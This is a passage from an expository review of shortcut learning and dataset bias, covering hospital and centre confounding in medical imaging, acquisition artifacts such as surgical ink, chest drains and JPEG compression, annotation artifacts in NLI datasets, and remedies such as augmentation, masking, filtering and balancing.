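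A second experiment isolates the effect better. Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the rates at the two hospitals varied. The third column below is calculated from those hospital rates.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
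|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. As the rates moved apart in either direction, its score at those two hospitals rose and its score in Indiana fell. The gains at the training hospitals are far outside the margin of error. The losses in Indiana are less certain because they rest on 39 cases, although the network scored lower there with all four unequal cohorts than with the balanced one.

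Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Among patients who had portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test X-rays.

### The same effect in current models

Pathologists now use foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue images. Their features can be used to train smaller classifiers. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (*Do Center Biases Propagate?*, 2026) tested six of these models on skin, breast and lung cancer, using four datasets that each had slides from two medical centres. They strengthened the association between centre and diagnosis in the training data while keeping the number of slides constant, and tested on slides where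 centre and diagnosis were unrelated.

They measured the association with Cramér's V, which for two centres and two diagnoses is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / M}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of slides and $\chi^2$ measures how far the four counts are from those expected if centre and diagnosis were independent. V is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each diagnosis comes from only one centre. It is 0.35 in the two-hospital example above, 0.49 in Zech's combined NIH and Mount Sinai data, and 0.87 in the Waterbirds training set.

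Accuracy generally fell as V rose from 0 to 1, but the models differed greatly. When Carretero and colleagues averaged accuracy over the whole range of V on one breast cancer dataset, the two models trained on both images and text scored between 86% and 91%, while the four trained only on images scored between 59% and 67%. The same biased training data can therefore lower accuracy much more with one set of features than with another.

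The researchers also tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes differences between centres in the average and spread of each feature. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. At V = 1, centre and diagnosis coincide in the training data, so the correction cannot separate differences between centres from differences between diseases.

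In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) had more success with corrections of this kind, which reduced but didn't eliminate the risk of errors due to the medical centre. They tested 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, a classifier could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model classified clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

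### One word for two structures

Zech and colleagues say their five-cohort experiment shows "confounder exploitation", but they created the differences in disease rates by choosing which patients to include. Under the definitions of Hernán and colleagues, this is selection, because they use "confounding" only for bias from a common cause and propose "selection bias" for bias from conditioning on a common effect, as happens when inclusion in a dataset depends on both cue and label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* finds that most machine-learning research uses "confounder" in a non-causal sense, and that some papers use it for any shortcut or misleading feature. It recommends "shortcut" in those cases.

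Epidemiologists had not been consistent either. Hernán and colleagues note that economists sometimes use "selection bias" for what epidemiologists call "confounding by indication". The term "healthy worker bias" covers both confounding and selection bias. If a study compares factory workers with the general public, good health is a common cause of having the job and living longer. If it follows only people who are still at work, it selects on employment, which both health and exposure to a chemical may have affected.

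Real datasets can be hard to classify even with clear definitions. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. This is confounding if we are interested in the X-rays each hospital takes, because the patients' condition affects both the hospital's mark and the diagnosis, but it is selection if we are interested in the whole population, because the hospitals have selected different people. Mount Sinai also labelled pneumonia more liberally, counting it as present if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so part of the gap in pneumonia rates may have nothing to do with the patients.

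The distinction matters most when the remedy for one problem creates the other. Hernán and colleagues give the example of HIV patients who may receive treatment at two points in time. Doctors base the second treatment decision on a patient's immune-cell count, which depends on the first treatment and on hidden damage to the immune system. That damage also affects the outcome, so ignoring the count confounds the estimated effect of the second treatment. But comparing only patients with the same count distorts the estimated effect of the first, because a treated patient whose count is still low probably has more hidden damage than an untreated patient with an equally low count. Inverse probability weighting can avoid both problems.

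In another of their examples, the distinction doesn't change the analysis. Researchers study whether physical activity affects heart disease, but only among firefighters. People who like physical activity are more likely to become firefighters and to be active. Parents' social and economic position also affects whether someone becomes a firefighter and, through childhood diet, their risk of heart disease. Activity and heart disease have no common cause, so this is selection bias, but the researchers should still compare people whose parents had similar positions, as they would for a confounder. The remedy therefore depends both on the type of bias and on whether the researchers know the inclusion rates or have measured a variable that lies between the cue and the label.

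The label itself can produce a cue, without selection or a common cause. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which are used to treat a collapsed lung and often appear in NIH X-rays of patients with that condition. A model that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital that treats the condition the same way, so testing it at other hospitals might not reveal the problem. Balancing disease rates between hospitals wouldn't help either. The model would fail on patients who had not yet received a tube, such as new arrivals in an emergency department, and these patients most need the diagnosis.

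## Capture and acquisition: traces of how data were recorded

Recording leaves many traces in data that are less obvious than a chest tube on an X-ray. Some come from photographers' habits, such as centring objects and showing mugs with the handle on the right, which Torralba and Efros called capture bias. Others are marks that people add. *RoentMod*, which presents a program that alters X-rays to expose shortcuts, mentions the markers that show the patient's left side. *OASIS* (2026) notes rulers, calibration charts and dark corners in public collections of skin images. The device, the site and the file processing also leave acquisition artifacts, some of which people can't see.

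Like any cue, these traces matter only if they correlate with the label. A ruler that appears in every picture is harmless, but if doctors measure mainly the lesions that worry them, the ruler becomes a cue for cancer.

### Ink on the skin

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without violet surgical ink on the skin, so each lesion served as its own control. They also cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

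| Pictures | Melanomas detected, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms but lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. As with the NIH classifier tested on Stanford's X-rays, the ranking of images degraded much less than the decisions made at the cutoff, so reporting only AUC would have hidden most of the problem.

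The cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than the pictures without ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. Perhaps it also removed other distractions or made the lesion fill more of the frame.

The paired pictures show that ink caused the errors, but not why. Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink had appeared more often on melanomas in the training images. Those images are proprietary, and the network might instead have mistaken dark violet ink for pigment. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) deliberately created the suspected association in public skin images by deleting benign lesions with ink and duplicating melanomas with ink, aiming for a similar level of bias on the same 130 pairs. An association in the training data is therefore enough to produce such errors, although the commercial network's errors may have had another cause.

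They then tried two forms of adversarial training to stop the network's internal features from revealing the ink. The training notably reduced the bias from ink and from the rulers they had superimposed on the test pictures.

### Chest drains

Researchers usually compare different patients with and without chest drains, because X-raying the same patient both ways is difficult. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. But the patients with drains may also have had collapses that were easier to see.

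*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compares small lung collapses with and without a drain, which helps show whether classifiers rely on the drain or whether collapses with drains are easier to see. Simple classifiers using the features of large pretrained networks mostly did well when a drain was present, but none did better than guessing when it was absent. If the collapses with drains had been easier to see, the networks should also have outlined them better, but they outlined both kinds poorly. After further training, the best network scored 0.248 with a drain and 0.308 without, where 1 is an exact match. The drain itself therefore seems to explain most of the difference in classification.

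The harm can also appear as a performance gap between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that drains were not equally common in men and women. On one large dataset, a classifier for collapsed lungs performed significantly differently for the two sexes, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the data by drain. They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. A non-significant difference could still be real, but drains, which are a trace of treatment, are a more promising explanation here than differences between male and female lungs.

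Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap with MedCLIP, a network trained on X-rays and medical text. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This doesn't rule out that MedCLIP uses drains as a shortcut. Their counts list healthy and diseased lungs separately for images with and without drains. If each AUC compares only images within one of these groups, the images all have drains or all lack them, so a drain can't help the ranking. The drain labels are also doubtful. An automatic classifier labelled drains in the images without collapsed lungs, and when the researchers looked at five of the images, three had a drain that the labels missed.

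### Compression and camera settings

Traces that people can't see are harder to study, because nobody can label them by looking. Stojnić and colleagues instead used the settings stored in image files, and first measured how strongly these go with the label in ordinary datasets. For JPEG compression and object class, Cramér's V was 0.047 in the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the one with about 21,000. For more than two categories, the measure becomes

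$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{M(k-1)}},$$

where $M$ is the number of images and $k$ is the number of compression settings or of classes, whichever is smaller.

Both values are low, and partly due to chance. If settings were assigned at random, some classes would still get more of one setting than others, giving a V of about $\sqrt{(K-1)/M}$, where $K$ is the larger number of categories. This is roughly 0.03 for the smaller ImageNet and 0.04 for the larger. Correcting for it (by subtracting the squares) leaves about 0.04 and 0.05, so the association is still stronger in the larger version.

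The researchers then measured how much compression interferes with recognition. They classified each test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar features. In one run, training pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture, and those of other classes had a different compression. In the other run, they reversed this. They used the gap in accuracy between the two runs as the measure of the network's sensitivity to compression. They also tested whether the network could match a smartphone picture to a digital-camera picture of the same thing, or the reverse, and whether the result depended on which kind of camera had taken the incorrect candidate pictures.

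Networks trained on the larger ImageNet were more sensitive in all four designs tested, but they had also seen more pictures and more classes, so this comparison can't single out the association as the cause. The recompression experiment described earlier helps here because the researchers set the association themselves. V was roughly the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a picture received its class's compression setting rather than a random one. Sensitivity rose with V, but the loss of accuracy on the original test pictures was too small to notice while the association was weak. At 100%, the features of two sample classes were almost completely mixed together, and the pictures grouped by compression instead.

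The features of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet held more information about compression than those from the 0% condition, but less than those from the conditions at 20% and above. The natural association therefore affects the network's features, but it is probably too weak to reduce accuracy much on ImageNet's own test.

After the first two of its five blocks of layers, every network examined could identify compression well. This ability declined in the deepest blocks of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept improving in the one trained with a strong association between compression and the label. Networks seem to pick up the trace either way and discard it later unless it helps predict the label.

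Camera settings are naturally associated with what a picture shows. About 40 million images in LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures, include a record of the camera's settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and that exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

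They drew three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each. In a random sample, the association between topic and camera settings had a V of 0.255. Keeping only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings raised it to 0.396, and balancing the topics within each combination lowered it to 0.166. The networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most sensitive to the type of camera and the least accurate at recognising objects, while those trained on the set with the weakest were the most accurate and tended to be the least sensitive. The result for accuracy is less clear because filtering by topic also changes the content of the training pictures.

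### Changing how people take the pictures

The most direct remedy is to prevent the trace. *DermAI* (2026) describes a smartphone app that tells clinicians not to mark the skin before taking a picture and helps them centre the lesion. It also records the phone model, so researchers can check whether it correlates with diagnosis. Centring every lesion also leaves a trace, but this is harmless as long as people using the trained model take their pictures in the same way.

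This does not help with existing pictures. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also think it unrealistic to expect every dermatologist to stop using ink and rulers, and they worry that doctors might perform worse without them.

### Augmentation and adjusted features

Randomly altering training pictures, known as augmentation, can remove a trace or make it a less reliable guide to the label. Stojnić and colleagues found that blur did little to counter camera traces, but adding colour jitter (random colour changes) and greyscale helped with both camera and compression traces.

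They also tried correcting an already trained network by adding one layer that transforms its features. They trained this layer against a classifier trained to identify the compression setting. This required no manual labeling, because the researchers had recompressed the images themselves. The table shows both remedies on a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, with sensitivity in percentage points.

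| Remedy | Sensitivity to compression | Sensitivity to resizing | Sensitivity to camera type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Blur, colour jitter and greyscale | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The added layer was trained only against compression, yet it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type. When the researchers instead strengthened the association with compression, the features also revealed more about resizing and camera make. This contradicts a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, in which reducing one shortcut amplified others. One possible reason is that compression, resizing and cameras all leave fine-grained patterns in the pixels, so a network may treat them as much the same cue.

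Using both remedies reduced the trace but did not remove it. A classifier could still identify the correct compression level out of six 24.7% of the time, down from 37.3% but above the 16.7% expected from guessing. The remedies lowered accuracy on the main task only a little, and adding the layer to several widely used pretrained networks left their accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly.

A network less sensitive to such traces should be more accurate on unfamiliar pictures. With the three augmentations, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions of objects. But training on greyscale pictures could help with sketches for reasons unrelated to cameras. The added layer gives better evidence because its training targeted only compression. It helped the most sensitive networks most and sometimes hurt less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2, which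 was trained without labels.

Augmentation can only work against an acquisition trace if it affects the trace more than the signal. Blurring removes fine compression patterns but leaves a thick line of ink visible, and flipping an X-ray moves a chest drain to the other side without removing it. Converting a skin image to greyscale would hide the violet of an ink marking, but it would also hide the lesion's colours.

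### Cutting out the trace

A mark confined to one part of an image can be cropped out or masked, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report that, according to Winkler and colleagues, an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping so that nothing important is lost. Ink on the lesion itself can't be cropped out. The skin around a lesion may also help with the diagnosis. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) found that classifiers trained on whole images did better than those trained on the lesion alone, although ink, rulers and patches were the artifacts that affected classifiers most.

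Other traces, such as scanner noise, cover the whole image, so masking one region doesn't remove them. Pedersen and colleagues wanted to know whether MedCLIP responded to this noise, but the images from one manufacturer also had an "R" in the corner, and they couldn't tell which of the two mattered.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, tested masking on networks they had trained on strongly biased data. To find the regions involved in a shortcut, they compared the image regions each network relied on with those used by two other networks, one trained to predict the label from roughly balanced data and one trained to predict the unwanted attribute. They then masked an eighth of each image, choosing the regions with the strongest evidence for the shortcut and avoiding, as far as possible, those most important for the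 task.

Masking often preserved accuracy, but its effect on the gap between the best and worst groups was inconsistent. The gap shrank for chest X-rays, where the shortcut was the patient's sex, but grew for Waterbirds and for tissue images from different medical centres. For skin lesions from two sources, it grew with one type of network and shrank modestly with another. Achara and colleagues suggest that where masking failed on the medical images, the shortcut was harder to separate spatially from the real evidence. They also warn that masked images are unlike anything in the training data, which can itself cause errors.

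### Processing every picture in the same way

Sometimes the trace can't be removed because the task depends on the same kind of detail. Programs that detect AI-generated images rely on faint patterns left by the generator, and blurring the images to hide compression could destroy those patterns too. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained with a strong association between compression and class were noticeably better at detecting such images than one trained on ordinary ImageNet.

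Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) show in *Fake or JPEG?* how compression becomes a shortcut in detecting generated images. Many datasets for this task store real photographs as JPEGs and generated images as PNGs, which lose no detail. When the researchers compressed the generated images, detectors tended to call them real. Compression could also have caused this by destroying the generator's patterns, so they tested real photographs that had never been compressed, which have no such patterns. One detector recognised 80% of these as real before compression, 95% after light compression and all of them after heavier compression.

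Generated images also came in a few fixed sizes, unlike the photographs. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the differences in both compression and size, two types of detector improved by more than 11 percentage points on images from generators they had not been trained on. Processing all the images the same way left the generator's patterns in place but prevented detectors from using the file format to identify generated images.

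Processing all images the same way at the end does not remove traces left earlier, however. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network only on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all compressed with the same high-quality settings. The network was still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to reproduce the traces in its own training images, along with their association with what the images show.

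## Labels and annotators: vague categories, uneven standards and written giveaways

"Label bias" can mean any of three problems that arise when people label or write a dataset's examples. A category can be vague, so labellers disagree about what belongs in it. Labellers at different sites can apply different standards, so the recorded label is wrong for some groups. People who write examples for an assigned label can use wording that reveals it, even if every label is correct.

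### Vague categories and uneven standards

In Torralba and Efros's example, one labeller calls something "grass" and another calls it "lawn". If the two get pictures at random, their disagreement adds noise but no shortcut, because nothing in a picture reveals who labelled it. But if one labels all the phone pictures and the other all the drone pictures, a model can use the camera type to predict the label. In both cases, the remedy is to define which label applies, merge the categories or accept both answers. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) lists missing guidelines among the causes of annotation bias. It recommends that experts in the field approve the instructions and that somebody check a statistically significant sample of the labels.

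Clear definitions don't help if different sites use different ones. Jones and colleagues call this an annotation disparity. Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels, for example, counted cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Testing can miss such a disparity. Suppose two clinics each X-ray 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. Clinic A records all 200, but clinic B records only the 100 severe cases. One model finds every case at both clinics. Another recognises the clinic from the image and applies that clinic's standard, so it matches the recorded labels better than the first model despite missing 100 cases at clinic B.

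| Model | Accuracy by recorded labels | Accuracy by true condition | Cases found at clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every case | 95% | 100% | 200 of 200 |
| Copies each clinic's standard | 100% | 95% | 100 of 200 |

On a test set labelled by the clinics, the worse model scores higher because clinic B labels its 100 mild cases as healthy. Balancing the clinics' recorded disease rates wouldn't correct those labels. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation is hard to interpret without reliable ground truth, and suggest relabelling the data under one consistent policy. Assuming a pattern in the errors sometimes makes it possible to correct the labels, but they warn that such assumptions may be too strong to justify.

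Some uneven standards are deliberate. When two patients' scans show the same features, doctors may diagnose osteoporosis in one and a similar disease in the other, because the two diseases are common at different ages. Jones and colleagues consider ordinary training suitable here, as long as the hospitals that use the model diagnose the same way.

### Sentences written to order

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out and "neutral" otherwise. The best-known dataset, SNLI, has about 550,000 sentence pairs. To build it, Samuel Bowman and colleagues showed online workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not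 true.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest that workers used simple strategies to write hypotheses for each label. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a detail that the caption didn't mention. This made neutral hypotheses longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

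The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors" and the sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick". Similar general words and purpose clauses appeared throughout the dataset.

A partial-input test can expose such artifacts. Researchers train a classifier on only part of each example, here the hypothesis, and check whether it beats always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, where such guessing gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, its accuracy was 53.9%, while guessing gives 35.4%.

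This shows that the clues exist, but not that models with access to both sentences use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided SNLI's test set into "easy" examples, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. In the hard examples, however, the clues tend to point to the wrong label, as they do for the waterbirds on land. A model that used only the same clues would score zero on them, so the full model must have used the premise as well.

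### What a partial-input test detects

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. The results are from test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they are from a development set.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
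|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | A program replaced words in the premise | 57.5% | 61.1% |

To find giveaway words, Poliak and colleagues calculated the share of a word's appearances that have a given label:

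$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

In the SNLI list, "Nobody" appears 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "asleep" appears 43 times, 91% of them in contradictions. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would appear in contradictions about a third of the time.

FN+ has few common giveaway words, but bad grammar can hint at the label. The program that generated its hypotheses often produced nonsense by swapping in a word that didn't fit, and such sentences rarely follow from the premise. In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

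Hypotheses in SPR state, for example, that somebody or something in an event was sentient. The network could label these correctly without the premise by using the fact that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't, which is world knowledge rather than an artifact. A high partial-input score can therefore come from workers' habits, a program's mistakes or facts about the world, and only the first two need a remedy.

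A low score can also mislead. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two language models scored between 21% and 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. However, the models were prompted rather than trained on the dataset's labelled hypotheses, so they couldn't learn which words its writers favoured for each label. This makes the test weaker than the ones from 2018.

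### Writers and their instructions

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for the habits of individual writers in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Only 84 people wrote OpenBookQA's 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%.

Telling a model who had written each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The gain of 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. Models could also recognise some writers from the text alone. The F1 score (which is lowered by both misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) was 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer and below 0.5 for the top MultiNLI writers.

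The next experiment tested models on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for each of five groups of these writers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Each group had written only about 1–2% of the questions, so the individual figures are rough. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the cases.

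Geva and colleagues tested whether some people just write harder questions. For each of the most productive writers in turn, they moved up to 30% of that person's examples into the training set, without changing its size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question sets, which wouldn't happen if the questions were simply hard. It barely changed on MultiNLI. The model might have learned a writer's favourite subjects rather than their style, but either would inflate the score on a random test set. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for training and testing.

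Written giveaways can come from the instructions that all the writers read. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the sample questions given to workers for 14 datasets. On average, 73% of a dataset's samples shared one pattern of wording, and so did about 60% of the examples that workers then wrote. In a dataset about time, all the sample questions about how long events last used the phrase "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any samples, the patterns were much less common.

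Most of these patterns don't give away the answer. A question that begins with "how long" can have any duration as its answer. The problem is the narrow range of questions, which is closer to what Torralba and Efros called selection bias. Parmar and colleagues found that models trained only on questions with the pattern did worse when the wording changed. The smaller models averaged an F1 of 56 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42 on the others, while the larger ones averaged 55 and 50. The comparison is a little unfair because only the smaller models' average includes DROP, a dataset where the score fell from 76 to 32. Without DROP, their gap is about 9 points, still about twice that of the larger models. Training on all the questions reduced the gap to 4 points for the smaller models and about 1 point for the larger ones.

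Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples. This could also help when instructions lead workers to write text that gives away the label, as SNLI's instructions seem to have done.

### When language models write the examples

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of online workers to write examples, but model-written text contains giveaways too. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written version.

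GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by putting the people in it somewhere else. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times across the 133,629 training pairs in its dataset. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's dataset, while the same approach barely beat guessing on SNLI. The models also reused words from their instructions, as the workers had. For example, "someone" and "catch", two of the words that signaled a neutral sentence in Llama's dataset, came from the sample neutral sentence in its prompt.

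Checking the labels would not have revealed any of this. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample of GPT-4's pairs, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. Relabelling GPT-4's sentences would change almost nothing, because the labels are already mostly right and the problem is in the wording. This is the main practical difference between annotation artifacts and uneven standards, which relabelling can reduce.

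These models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied sentences. But the problem also affects tests in current use. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 benchmarks using six simple features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a classifier that never saw the question identified correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC was 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs real medical conclusions with false ones written by a model, but only 0.591 on SNLI.

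The worst case was HaluEval QA, where the classifier reached an AUC of 0.973. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. In HaluBench, a later benchmark, 10,000 of the 14,900 test examples are copied from HaluEval QA, and the classifier did almost as well on those.

Models can also do well on multiple-choice tests when they see only part of the input. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, a test with ten choices for each question about an image, when the model was given only the answer choices. The paper also suggests that choices written by language models make such shortcuts more common.

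Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) doubt that answering from the choices alone is always a flaw. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, they gave 12 language models only the answer choices from three benchmarks, with no extra training. All did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering ARC questions. The models sometimes relied on a superficial clue, as when one chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question and answered correctly, their guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly.

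Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer, though the reasoning in this study passed several standard checks. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Still, their results are a good reason to check how a model succeeds before discarding a question. In one case, a model that saw only the choices picked the one object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct answer to a kitchen item, the model could no longer solve the question from the choices alone.

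*BenchMarker* (2026) supports this distinction. Questions that models could answer from the choices alone were much easier in the full test, but questions flagged as containing actual shortcuts were slightly harder than the rest.

### Filtering and rewriting

The simplest way to reduce an artifact is to remove the examples that show it most strongly. Namjoo and colleagues do this for TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pair of answers that most reinforces the negation pattern, then restoring any pairs that don't raise the AUC above a chosen limit. They kept 476 of the 790 pairs and reduced the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. But TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial, and filtering by negation probably removes some of the most typical questions.

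Filtering can also create a new artifact. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains "no". The remaining sentences with "no" would then all be neutral or entailed, so the word would still be a clue, but to different labels. They prefer to balance such words across the labels.

This requires new sentences, because the missing entailments that begin with "nobody" were never written. With the photo editor's kind of selection bias, someone can go back to the rejected pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a language model to write the missing entailments. In its new validation set, 50% of the sentences containing "nobody is" are contradictions, down from 100%, and the other half are entailments, so the phrase still rules out "neutral". Adding the new sentences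 also left only a sixth of the combined data neutral, which makes the label easier to guess.

Another option is to leave the data unchanged and give less weight in training to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that removing this correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by just 0.20 points. However, SNLI's test set is a poor measure of the benefit, because models can score well on it by using the same artifacts.

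### How much should a dataset be balanced?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. For every feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a word, and every label $y$ in a set $Y$, they require

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}.$$

This applies even to "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually indicates a good review, but a competent reader knows that "not amazing" doesn't. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation helps someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately, but they want to remove it to test whether a machine understands how the words combine.

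They model a biased writer as someone who thinks of balanced examples but rejects some of them. If the writer rejects a share $r_i$ of the negative examples containing a word and none of the positive ones, the share of positive examples among those with the word becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r_i)} = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}.$$

At $r_i = 0.9$, this is 91%. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't lower it, but does make smaller biases detectable. If a word appears $n$ times, a share $\hat p$ of them with some label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias, the test statistic is

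$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

With three labels, a word that appears with one of them 36% of the time has a $z$ of about 0.6 if it occurs 100 times, which could easily be chance, but about 18 if it occurs 100,000 times. By this test, SNLI has many more artifacts than earlier analyses found, including ordinary words like "for" and "to".

These weak correlations seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words with no other text. On SNLI, the words most associated with a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the words least associated with it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

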